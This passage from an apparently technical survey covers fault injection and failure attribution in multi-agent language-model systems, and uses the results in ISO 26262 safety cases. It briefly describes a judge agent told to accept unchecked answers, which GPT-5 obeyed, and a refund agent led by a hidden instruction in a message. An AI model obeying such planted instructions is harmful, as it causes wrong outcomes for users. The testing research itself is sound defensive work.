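- Rule: ordinary code handles the problem, for example by deleting duplicate messages.
- Prompt: an agent's role description keeps it on its proper task.
- Reasoning: the model notices that something is wrong or works out what is missing.

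Mechanisms such as retries corrected every tool error that triggered them, but in the worst case only about 61% of those tasks then succeeded. Rules worked well against rerouted messages, but the researchers could inject these faults only in MetaGPT. The reasoning tier counted as active in every run with invented facts, yet MetaGPT with DeepSeek-V3 kept only 23.3% of its successes in those runs, so a high activation rate is weak evidence of recovery.

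### Obeying a bad instruction

A stronger model can make a team more vulnerable to corrupted instructions. Jia and colleagues told the judge in the Table-Critic team to trust the answering agent without checking, and put errors into that agent's reasoning. The team kept 70.6% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5. GPT-5 followed the instruction and accepted the errors, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the answers anyway.

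This effect is large, but it comes from two models in one team. The same fault reduced success to zero in MetaGPT and Camel, where disobedience did not prevent failure. With invented facts, MetaGPT kept 45.3% of its successes using GPT-5, the stronger model, and 23.3% using DeepSeek-V3.

Developers could put essential checks in ordinary code, where a corrupted prompt cannot disable them. Choosing a weaker judge because it ignores bad instructions would be a mistake, since it may ignore good ones too. Injecting one fault at a time would have missed the judge's vulnerability to corrupted prompts, which appears only when an error coincides with the failure of the safeguard meant to catch it.

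### Lost and incomplete messages

Zhou and colleagues studied faults in the messages between agents in over 29,000 runs. Their 100 tasks included online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work. They built three workflows in AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents:

- In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a decision agent.
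- In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor gives the task to one worker and judges the evidence that comes back.
- The flat workflow is the sequential one with an extra line, which carries a copy of the evidence directly from the worker to the decision agent.

The main experiment used six types of fault. One lost a request the worker needed. The other five affected the later handoff of the worker's evidence, which was lost, arrived too late, was incomplete, contained wrong information or was replaced by an old message. The experiment scheduled 16,200 faults and applied 15,882 of them, and 80.2% of the runs with an applied fault ended in failure.

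The 80.2% failure rate is an average across three workflows, so it depends heavily on the mix of teams. The flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of its faulted runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%. Testing only flat teams would have given a failure rate of 47%.

In 1,408 matched cases, switching models rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. All three models were fairly small or inexpensive, so the most capable models might rescue more.

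Silent failures, 20.7% of the failures with complete detection records, were far more common with some faults than with others.

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Incomplete evidence | 76.2% |
| Wrong information in the evidence | 26.3% |
| An old message in place of the evidence | 10.0% |
| Lost request to the worker | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

As with tool replies, the silent failures came mostly from messages that still looked normal. But the 76.2% also reflects strict grading. In one run, the team answered correctly but failed because the grader also required three pieces of evidence that the fault had removed.

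Grading may also explain why the most harmful fault differed so much between tasks. In software repair, the flat workflow failed in 100% of runs with incomplete evidence and 3.1% of runs with wrong information. The direct line still carried the complete evidence, so a missing copy cannot explain the 100% failure rate. In online shopping, incomplete evidence caused failure in 53.0% of runs and wrong information in 99.6%. Testers should not apply a ranking of message faults from one kind of task to another.

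The effect of a lost message also depended on whether the team could get the information again. In website administration, the worker consulted the site repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of the sequential and hierarchical workflows in which one tool result was lost. In 82 of them, the team later received another table from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 all failed. When the final evidence was lost instead, the worker had already finished its search, and none of the 110 matching runs succeeded.

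### Restoring the evidence

Zhou and colleagues then tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. Execution protection resends lost messages and removes duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it is not. Without protection, 106 runs failed. Execution protection prevented 72 of these failures, and evidence protection prevented only the other 34. A team needs both because messages can get lost or arrive with wrong content, and each protection handles only one of these problems.

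Fetching the evidence again works only if the fault does not also affect the new copy. The researchers tested this by spreading the same corruption to more of the messages. Each cell below shows how many of 18 runs succeeded, first without either kind of protection, then with both.

| Messages affected | Sequential workflow | Flat workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The first handoff of evidence | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
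| The first handoff and the repeated deliveries | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path for the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The flat workflow withstood corruption of the repeated deliveries because its direct line still carried good evidence. Once the fault also reached that line, protection could not help. In the vaccination example, if the worker had read the wrong allergy field, a second copy of its list would contain the same error, so the checker would have to consult the patient records itself.

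A second path can also hide a problem. In one test, the flat workflow completed every faulted run even without evidence protection, but an agent accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of those runs. Adding the protection removed these mistakes without changing the success rate, so a tester who looked only at the final result would have concluded that it did nothing.

The direct line mainly prevented failures that were easy to see. In matched runs with complete records, the flat workflow failed 32.1% of the time and the sequential workflow 94.6%. But silent failures were almost as common in the flat runs (16.6%) as in the sequential runs (17.6%), and they made up about half of the flat workflow's failures.

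Protecting evidence need not add much work. Zhou and colleagues compared a version that always fetched the evidence again with one that did so only after a failed check. In clean runs, the second version made two fewer web requests per run, a reduction of 13% to 15%, and had the same success rate.

### Are hierarchical teams robust?

An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion about hierarchies. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six existing teams with one faulty agent at a time. They either rewrote the agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors directly into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines of each message. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear teams. However, the paper's conclusion reports drops of 12.1% and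 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods, which cannot average 5.5%, so the exact size of the effect is unclear.

The two studies tested very different things under the same names.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An agent keeps making mistakes | A message gets lost, delayed or damaged |
| Main injection point | The agent that does most of the work, such as the programmer | The handoff of finished evidence |
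| Tasks | Programming, mathematics, translation, comparing texts | Web tasks, software repair, office work |
| Hierarchical team | A higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer | A supervisor with one worker |
| Flat team | Agents that all talk to one another | A sequence with an extra direct line |
| Measure | Drop in the average score | Success rate with faults |

In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams, several agents worked on the same problem, so the higher-level agent could receive a good answer even if one of them was faulty. For example, the debate system MAD has a judge and two debaters, only one of which was faulty. The supervisor in the message study had one worker and one source of evidence, so losing that evidence ended the task. The flat team had a second copy of the evidence, which the fault could not damage because the direct line branched off before the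 injection point.

The two studies' results are consistent if robustness depends on whether the final agent can get good information by another route. In both studies, the most robust team had such a route. Neither study shows that hierarchical or flat teams are robust in general.

The choice of faults also affected how large the flat team's advantage looked. In the main experiment, where five of the six faults affected the final evidence, its success rate was about 50 percentage points higher than the other teams'. In another comparison, where only two of the five faults affected the final evidence, its advantage over the sequential team averaged about 22 points. That advantage was 66.5 points when the evidence was lost, 42.3 points when it was wrong, and less than one point for each of the other three faults.

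The extra route also has to suit the fault. The direct line in the flat workflow would not protect the team from a worker that keeps making mistakes, because both lines would carry the same mistakes. Two workers that gather the evidence separately would help against both a faulty worker and a lost message. Giving the supervisor in the message study a second worker would test this explanation. If it is right, the hierarchical team should then usually survive losing a single handoff.

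Other details of the study by Huang and colleagues may have made hierarchical teams look better. The study tested only two systems with each structure. One linear and one flat system did only programming, the task that errors harmed most, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks.

Inserted errors also improved the results in 11 cases, 8 of which involved hierarchical teams. In an example from Camel, Huang and colleagues inserted an obvious error into a program that already contained another one. The second agent noticed the inserted error and asked for a correction, and the team then fixed both errors.

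### Connections, centres and chains

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of topology better because it gave every team five agents, the same models and the same tasks. The agents answered yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with a stereotype, always yes for men and no for women, and added a sexist justification.

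Qwen3-8B adopted the stereotype most often. In a chain, where each agent saw only the previous agent's answer, replacing one answer could change the next agent's answer in 25% to 32% of cases. In a fully connected team, few answers changed even when the researchers replaced the answers of three of the five agents. Every agent had read the case and formed its own opinion before the discussion, so the agents received other opinions along with the stereotype.

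In a star network, one central agent exchanges answers with four outer agents. Replacing the central agent's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' answers and 22% of its own later answers. Replacing the answers of one to three outer agents changed almost none of the central agent's final answers. A hierarchical team may therefore tolerate a faulty worker but not a faulty supervisor, so a fault-injection campaign should test faults in both roles.

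Huang and colleagues had also put faults into higher-level agents. Camel solved 25.3% of the programming problems with a faulty instructing agent and 29.3% with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, the figures were 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer. The differences are only seven or eight problems, so they add little to the evidence from the star.

Chataigner and colleagues attributed to the injected answers only the changes beyond the normal variation between clean runs, which was substantial for some models.

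Connections can also help an error spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a falsehood grows in a team and finds that it spreads at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ,

where β measures how easily agents pass the falsehood on and δ how easily they correct it. A is a matrix that records who sends messages to whom, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. If every agent in a team of five can send messages to the other four, ρ(A) is 4. In a chain with messages going only forwards, ρ(A) is 0, so the condition never holds. But a chain can still fail, because a falsehood does not have to multiply to reach the last agent. The condition is a warning about growth, not a measure of how likely the final answer is to be wrong.

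A plainly stated falsehood had almost no effect in most settings, but one worded to suit the sender's role and hide its purpose corrupted far more results.

*AgentChaos*, an open-source tool from IntelligentDDS, injects faults into the replies that agents receive from the service that runs their model. For instance, it can return a server error or cut a reply off after 30% of its length. The table shows how many percentage points four teams lost on a set of programming problems, averaged over different faults.

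| Team | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (evolutionary) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

AgentChaos states that the teams rank in the same order with all four models, but these figures contradict that. The debate team lost the second most with Claude and the least with GPT-5.2. Only the pipeline held the same rank throughout, losing the most with every model. That fits the results for chains, although a test of one pipeline cannot show whether its sequential structure or something else caused the losses.

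### Long runs and several faults at once

Most of these tests end after a single task, such as writing a program or answering a question. A deployed team may work for months and carry its memories from one task to the next, so a false entry could affect hundreds of tasks. *From Spark to Fire* found that late corrections were less effective because false information had accumulated in the agents' context. Detecting the falsehood did not reliably stop it unless the team also undid its effects or isolated the source. To study longer-term effects, a tester could put one false entry into a team's memory, run a hundred consecutive tasks and record when the team stops using it.

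Simultaneous faults have received less attention than single ones. Huang and colleagues used one faulty agent at a time, and Zhou and colleagues left most persistent and correlated faults to future work. The few existing results are worrying. In tests with AgentChaos, faults in every reply from the model lowered success by up to 62 percentage points and largely erased the differences between teams. Combinations of faults lowered MapCoder's success by up to 86 points.

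Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report better results with six faulty agents in a team of seven. But the "faulty" agents used a weaker model and could still answer correctly or change their answers, and each test had only ten questions. With agents arranged in a star, the effect of a faulty central agent depended on the task. On questions about safe and unsafe requests, the team was right 10% of the time with a faulty central agent and 90% with a healthy one. On mathematics, it was right 80% and 90% of the time, respectively.

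Testing every combination of faults in every topology would take too many runs. *From Local Errors to System Failures* offers a possible shortcut, a model that uses measurements of each agent's response to errors to predict the whole team's response. Testers could use it to choose which combinations to test, but they would still have to run the most dangerous ones.

Corrupting only one agent's answer probably makes redundancy look more effective than it is, because the other agents' answers stay intact. Language models' errors are often correlated, so a second agent may misread the same patient records in the same way as the first. Testers can imitate this by replacing several agents' answers with the same wrong one.

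## Tracing a failure to its cause and checking the repair

The component that shows a failure is often not the one that caused it. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of four agents that makes short videos. The director agent was supposed to end the work once the video was ready, but it got stuck in a loop because a setting stopped any agent from speaking twice in a row. After making the video, the director could not send the message to end the work, and no change to its prompt would have helped.

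The same problem arises between the steps of a single agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. Issuing the refund does the harm, but the agent made the mistake earlier, when it decided to give the refund.

### Why it helps to know the fault

When a system fails in normal use, nobody knows the cause for certain, so someone reads the trace and marks the step that looks like the decisive mistake. Researchers often use these labels to score diagnosis methods, but some of the labels are easy to guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step matched the label 88% of the time on one set of customer-service tasks and 96% on another.

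A tester who injects a fault knows what went wrong, where and when, and can check a diagnosis against those facts. This works only if the fault caused the failure, so the system should usually succeed at the same task without the fault. The injection must also leave no accidental clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes an agent system in which the recorded reasoning stops at the injected error. A diagnosis method could find that error just by looking for where the reasoning ends.

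### Comparing traces and replaying a run

A tester who knows the fault may still not know which later component turned it into a failure. For example, the triage assistant might receive an outdated guideline and give an urgent patient an appointment two weeks away.

| Step | Baseline run | Faulted run |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's message | Tight chest since this morning | The same |
| Guideline | Current version | Last year's version |
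| Model's summary | "Chest tightness since this morning" | "Tight chest, began today" |
| Urgency rating | Urgent | Routine |
| Appointment | Today | In two weeks |

The tester can trace the failure as follows:

1. Record the inputs and outputs of every component in both runs.
2. Align the two traces. Matching steps by their purpose works better than matching them by number, because one run may contain an extra retry.
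3. Find the first meaningful difference after the fault. Here it is the rating, because the two summaries mean the same thing. If a difference also appears between baseline runs, it is probably normal variation.
4. Replay the faulted run up to a chosen step, replace one output and let the system continue.
5. Repeat the replay many times, with and without the replacement.

If restoring the current guideline usually makes the rating urgent, the outdated guideline caused the failure. If the tester keeps the outdated guideline and corrects only the rating, the replay shows whether the booking tool then works correctly. The captioning study corrected components' outputs in a similar way.

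In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built SymTrace, a replay tool for teams of agents. It records every reply from the language model and the tools. During a replay, it restarts the team and checks each request against the original. If the request matches, SymTrace returns the recorded reply; if it differs, the replay stops. From a chosen step onwards, the model and tools run live again.

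The researchers tried to reproduce 536 failures on web tasks. Restarting the task from scratch reproduced the same failure 68.0% of the time, and replaying recorded steps did so 80.8% of the time. Most replays reused only two or three steps. When they reused at least nine, replay's advantage grew from 13 to 26 percentage points.

A replay with a replaced output may also succeed by luck. To allow for this, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, compare it with a placebo, which repeats the agent's original action at the same step:

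effect = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

In one study, researchers asked 13 language models to repair 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop by replacing one action. To test each repair, they continued the run five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. The best model's replacements succeeded 55.8% of the time, 51.3 percentage points more than the original actions.

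The placebo has to start at the same step because the chance that a run recovers by luck depends on where the replay starts. Canale and Soulis kept only failed runs that rarely recovered when replayed from the first irreversible action, but when they repeated the original action at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

In one run, the agent paid several refunds correctly and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Most of the models replaced the email, and usually all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model instead changed the refund just before the email. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund. Without the original refund as a placebo, this change would have looked useless rather than harmful, although a difference of three runs could be due to chance.

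### When a replay misleads

A restored copy of a system can differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of them when tools failed 20% of the time.

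The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Restoring this position removed all the differences between the replays and the original runs. The final outcomes matched in every case, so comparing only those would have missed the problem. Testers should therefore compare a replay with the original run step by step.

Replay also requires tools that the tester can reset or imitate, because otherwise every replay could make a real booking.

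Some failures have no single decisive step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 47 failed runs of a programming agent. They restarted each run from many different steps, about 331 times in total, to measure how the chance of success changed. In 30 of the runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through, often while the agent was still reading code.

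The researchers also asked four language models to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The measured chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps the models named, but many of these measurements used only 16 restarts on each side of the step and could have missed small drops. The step with the largest drop was itself uncertain, since the full procedure identified the exact step only 28% of the time in simulations. Some of the other 181 answers may therefore have been right.

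### AgentChaosBench

*When Agentic Executions Fail* used injected faults to test how well language models diagnose problems from traces. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench (separate from the AgentChaos tool), covers five systems with three to five agents each. The systems write database queries, books, social media posts and web pages, and assess job applicants.

The researchers ran each system on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, producing 275 traces. The faults affected tools, the language model's input, messages between agents, and guardrails (checks that should block forbidden requests). The researchers removed all markers of the injection from the traces. They used a program to compare each faulty trace with the clean run and confirm that the fault had left a sign in the trace.

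Five language models then had to name the fault and the affected component. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault as its first choice in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with 9% for random guessing. It found the right component in 31% of the traces where the fault had a specific location, and got both right in 22%. The four smaller models named the right fault in 13.6% to 19.2% of traces.

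The table shows how often DeepSeek-v4-pro had the right fault among its first three choices.

| Fault | Traces, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 |
| Message between agents times out | 23 |
| Slow tool | 11 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 10 |
| Slow reply between agents | 7 |
| Altered tool output | 4 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | 3 |
| Same tool call repeated | 2 |
| Bypassed guardrail | 1 |
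| Oversized reply | 0 |

The two faults at the top produce an explicit error. For the other eight, the model had the right answer among its first three choices 19% of the time, less than the 27% expected from picking three of the eleven options at random. The model missed most of the repeated calls even though the trace listed how often each call occurred. A simple program could have counted them, but the benchmark tested only language models.

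Showing the models a clean run of the same task helped them detect some faults. For Qwen3-14B, one of the smaller models, it raised detection of oversized replies by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It did not help with bypassed guardrails. According to the study, this is because the guardrail also approves harmless requests in the clean run. In that case the bypass changed nothing and no method could have found it, so a fair test needs requests that the working guardrail would block.

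Diagnosis is also hard when there are several faults. *POIROT* (2026) injected faults into a simulated team of clinical agents, and the best method correctly identified 29.0% of the fault combinations. When the first agent was at fault, a single language model usually attributed the fault to a later agent or reported no fault.

### SETA's failure contribution score

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) uses statistics to find weak components in systems of several neural networks. The method does not require the correct outputs. It alters an input in a way that should not matter, such as adding fog to a photograph, and checks whether each component's output stays consistent. For example, an object detector should not report new objects because of the fog.

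A test counts as failed if at least one component breaks one of its consistency rules. Let Zᵢ be 1 if component i breaks a rule and 0 if it does not. Component i's failure contribution is

FCᵢ = number of failed tests with Zᵢ = 1 ÷ number of failed tests.

With m components, the share of the blame that component i receives is

αᵢ = FCᵢ ÷ (FC₁ + FC₂ + … + FCₘ).

SETA also adds to a component's count if the alteration changes whether the component runs at all.

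Suppose a detector breaks a rule in 90 of 100 failed tests, and a classifier that receives its output breaks one in 60. Their failure contributions are 0.9 and 0.6, so the detector gets 60% of the blame and the classifier 40%. But if all 60 of the classifier's errors came from bad detections, repairing the detector would remove them too. The score can't show this, but replaying the tests with correct detections would. The score also counts errors that never affect the system's final output because a later component masks them.

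Chowdhury and D'Souza applied SETA to a rail inspection system with one object detector and five classifiers, of which only two ran during the tests. These are some of the published scores:

| Component | Brightness | Fog | Snow | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Speed sign classifier | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Main signal classifier | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.013 |

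The paper presents these numbers as values of αᵢ, but shares of blame should add up to 1, and the column totals range from 0.10 to 1.05. The numbers look more like error rates. The detector scored highest for every type of image damage, so it is a sensible place to start looking.

The researchers checked SETA by using it to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers that worked side by side. The estimates were within two percentage points of the true values. SETA identified the wrong classifier as the weakest, though its accuracy differed from that of the true weakest by only 0.16 points. None of the classifiers received another's output, so the check could not show whether SETA separates causes from consequences. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their score measures correlation, not causation.

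*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) describes a related statistical method for teams of agents. On a benchmark of 184 failed runs, the method correctly identified the action that caused the failure in 29.35% of them.

### Repairs that work only together

Suppose the triage assistant handles 60% of cases correctly when it receives an outdated guideline. Repair A adds a publication date to every guideline. Repair B is an instruction for the language model to look for a newer version if the guideline is more than a year old.

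| | Without repair B | With repair B |
|---|---|---|
| Without repair A | 60% | 61% |
| With repair A | 58% | 85% |

Repair A alone lowers the success rate by 2 points, and repair B alone raises it by 1. If their effects simply added up, both together would give 59%. The actual figure is 85%, so the interaction is 26 points:

85 − 58 − 61 + 60 = 26.

The model does not use the date without an instruction to check it, and it cannot follow that instruction without a date, so a team that tested each repair alone would probably discard both.

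Measuring an interaction takes more runs than measuring a single effect, because all four success rates are uncertain. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction is about 8 to 44 points.

Shah describes the opposite case, in which a failure happens only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so each one looks fully responsible. Shah's method divides the responsibility by averaging each step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In a simulated failure of this kind, the two steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an unrelated third step scored about zero.

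Ten possible repairs can be combined in 1,024 ways, too many to test. The team can instead apply all the repairs at once and then remove one at a time. In the example, removing either repair would lower the success rate from 85% to about 60%, so both are necessary. This shortcut can miss two repairs that do the same job, because removing only one of them changes nothing.

### What a repair must pass

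A repair should pass three kinds of test:

| Test | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The original fault | Last year's guideline, in the same cases | The repair does not work |
| Variants that the team did not use to design the repair | A guideline from three years ago, or one with no date | The repair works only for the original example |
| Clean tasks | The current guideline | The repair causes delays, false alarms or new mistakes |

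Variants matter because a repair can be too narrow, as resending lost messages was for messages with wrong content.

Each test also needs repeated runs without the repair, because a team might otherwise blame the repair for failures that would have happened anyway. When Luan and colleagues reran the 536 failed tasks up to three times without changing anything, 6.9% succeeded. They also reran 54 successful tasks three times each, and 39 failed at least once.

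A correct answer does not prove that the repair worked either. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They never found the weather records, but in one rerun they guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the grader accepted that answer. The tester should therefore check the trace to confirm that the repaired step now works.

### Overfitting to the team's own faults

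A team can overfit its repairs to the faults it injects. If the interceptor always swaps in last year's guideline, a repair that rejects every document with last year's date will pass all the tests but still accept a guideline from three years ago. A repair can also depend on an accidental feature of the interceptor, such as a field that the interceptor always leaves out.

Trying many repairs on the same tests makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by luck. If each of 20 useless repairs has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

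Held-out faults reduce this risk. The team sets them aside before designing the repair and uses them only for the final test. Held-out tasks serve a similar purpose. In *Harness-R1* (2026), a language model studied ten failures on each of three benchmarks and changed the software around the agent. The changes raised the success rate on 1,270 other tasks by 8.9 percentage points. The repairs therefore worked on new tasks, but those tasks did not necessarily contain new kinds of fault.

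In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a small tool-using agent with five types of fault, including temporary errors, outages and stale data. Two other types were held out for testing: a reply with a missing field, and a tool that makes a change but reports a timeout. The timeout is a particularly useful test because an agent that has learned to retry after temporary errors might wrongly retry here too.

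Passing a held-out test shows that a repair works beyond the examples used to develop it, but not how the system will handle faults that nobody thought of. Testing two held-out fault types on hundreds of tasks gives precise results for those two types but little evidence about others. Faults chosen by another team, or taken from incidents after the repair, are a stronger test because the designers could not have had them in mind. Once the designers use a held-out fault to improve the repair, it becomes an ordinary regression test, and they need a new held-out fault for the next final check.

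## Using the results in a safety case

After a fault-injection campaign, somebody has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. It contains a claim about safety, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a self-driving car's camera sometimes freezes and keeps sending the same image. The developers count it as a hazard if the car comes within 1 metre of another road user. One small branch of their safety case could look like this:

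| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Frozen images cause a hazard less than once in 10,000 hours of driving |
| Argument | The hazard rate is the rate of freezes times the chance that a freeze leads to a hazard |
| Evidence about the fault | The camera froze 10 times in 10,000 hours of test driving |
| Evidence about its effect | Testers injected 1,000 freezes in a simulator, and 20 led to a hazard |
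| Assumptions | Customers' cameras freeze no more often than the test cameras, the simulator is accurate, and the injected freezes resemble real ones in length and timing |

Each assumption needs its own evidence. Assumptions about when faults occur are easy to get wrong. For example, if a car's camera mostly freezes when it overheats in slow summer traffic, real freezes will happen when other cars are close, but the testers may have injected freezes evenly across all kinds of driving.

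### Calculating the risk

The camera freezes about once per 1,000 hours, and 2% of the injected freezes lead to a hazard, so

hazard rate = 1/1,000 per hour × 0.02 = 2/100,000 per hour.

That is one hazard in 50,000 hours, well within the claim. But fault injection measures only the 2%. If the camera really freezes once per 100 hours, the hazard rate is one in 5,000 hours and the claim is false, even though the injection results are still correct. Any error in the fault rate makes the estimated hazard rate wrong by the same factor.

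Both numbers also have sampling error. With 10 freezes in 10,000 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000 hours. With 20 hazards in 1,000 injections, the interval for the probability that a freeze causes a hazard is about 1.2% to 3.1%. Multiplying the two upper limits gives roughly 6 hazards in 100,000 hours, which still meets the claim. Ten times as many injections with the same hazard rate would narrow the second interval to about 1.7% to 2.3%, but would not improve the estimate of how often cameras freeze. At that point the developers should collect more driving data.

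If none of the 1,000 injected freezes had led to a hazard, the 3/n bound would give an upper limit of 0.3%, or 3 hazards in a million hours.

The 2% has to come from a representative sample of freezes. A guided search targets harmful faults, so its success rate should not be used in this formula.

A branch like this also covers only one fault. Fifty such faults, each causing 2 hazards in 100,000 hours, would together cause about one hazard in 1,000 hours.

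### When nobody has defined the hazard

The calculation needs a hazard that a program can detect. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, showed what testers miss without one. They replayed recorded messages in nine robots and robot software systems, changed some of the values, and looked for crashes and violations of safety invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a speed limit.

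Only one of the five commercial and military systems came with a concrete safety specification. In that system, 22 of the 27 bugs showed up only because the testers checked invariants. For the other systems, the testers had to work out invariants from manuals or normal behaviour, and these revealed 16 of 48 bugs. (The paper's text and table disagree about two of these systems, but the share is about a third either way.)

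The contrast is larger for complex invariants, which depend on time or on the robot's state, such as a rule that a robot must stop within two seconds of someone pressing the emergency brake. These invariants revealed 11 bugs in the system with a specification and 3 in all the others. Without a specification, a tester can guess that a robot should not exceed its top speed, but is unlikely to guess the two-second limit. However, only one system had a specification, so some of the difference may come from the system itself.

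Some of the violations were simple. The drone software ArduPilot broke its speed limit even in normal operation, because the combined speed could exceed the limit while the speed in each direction stayed below it. A drone flying 4 metres per second north and 3 metres per second east is moving at 5 metres per second. The testers also found that the arm of a robot that assists people could hit the robot's own body. The developers didn't fix this, and a collision during use later destroyed the part at the end of the arm.

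All of these failures can happen without the software crashing. A campaign that looks only for crashes can therefore support the claim that the software keeps running, but not the claim that the robot is safe.

### ISO 26262 and malfunctions

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and it covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, the most demanding, based on how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Hazards below level A are rated QM, for quality management.

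In Part 4 of the standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) rates fault injection for six testing purposes. In the table, "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation either way.

| What the test should show | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software together meet the safety requirements | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
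| The detection of hardware faults works | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| The complete system meets the safety requirements | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| The system's safety mechanisms work correctly and in time | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| The vehicle meets the safety requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| The safety mechanisms work correctly and in time in the vehicle | o | + | ++ | ++ |

These are recommendations, even at level D. Developers must choose an appropriate combination of test methods and justify their choice. A company could comply without fault injection if it gave good reasons for using other methods. For the three rows about fault detection and safety mechanisms, testing itself is only recommended at the lower levels.

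ISO recommends fault injection because ordinary tests rarely reach safety mechanisms, which do nothing in normal operation. It also warns that injection at system level works only for simple faults, such as a pin stuck at one value. Piper, Winter and colleagues point out in *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection* that the standard gives very little guidance on designing and running the experiments. Two companies could therefore both report that they had done fault injection after running very different campaigns.

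The standard keeps the two factors in the risk calculation separate. For hazards at levels C and D, developers should set one target for failure rates and another for diagnostic coverage, the share of failures that the safety mechanisms catch. Fault injection can provide evidence only about the coverage.

### Hazards without a malfunction

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken, because of the limits of its design or foreseeable misuse. ISO 21448 covers these hazards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that lets its driver take both hands off the wheel only on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but its software places it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane.

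Under ISO 26262, this hazard gets only a QM rating, partly because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the developers must assess the remaining risk, because the mistake could cause severe injuries and a driver might not be able to correct it.

The two standards overlap in testing. A position error of 20 metres could come from a broken satellite receiver, which is a malfunction, or from signals bouncing off buildings, which is a normal limitation. The tester can inject the same error for both and check whether the car offers hands-off driving, but needs a separate estimate of how often each cause produces the error.

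Abbaspour and colleagues mention one undesired event per million kilometres as a possible target for the remaining risk. At an average speed of 50 km/h, the frozen camera would cause 0.4 hazards per million kilometres, so this single fault would account for 40% of the target. If the true fault rate were ten times the estimate, it would cause four times as many hazards as the target allows.

### Standards for AI and autonomy

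ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and adds to the other two standards. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, link each one to requirements for the training data, and test the AI system both on its own and inside the larger system. After release, they must keep monitoring it and approve any modified version again before it returns to use.

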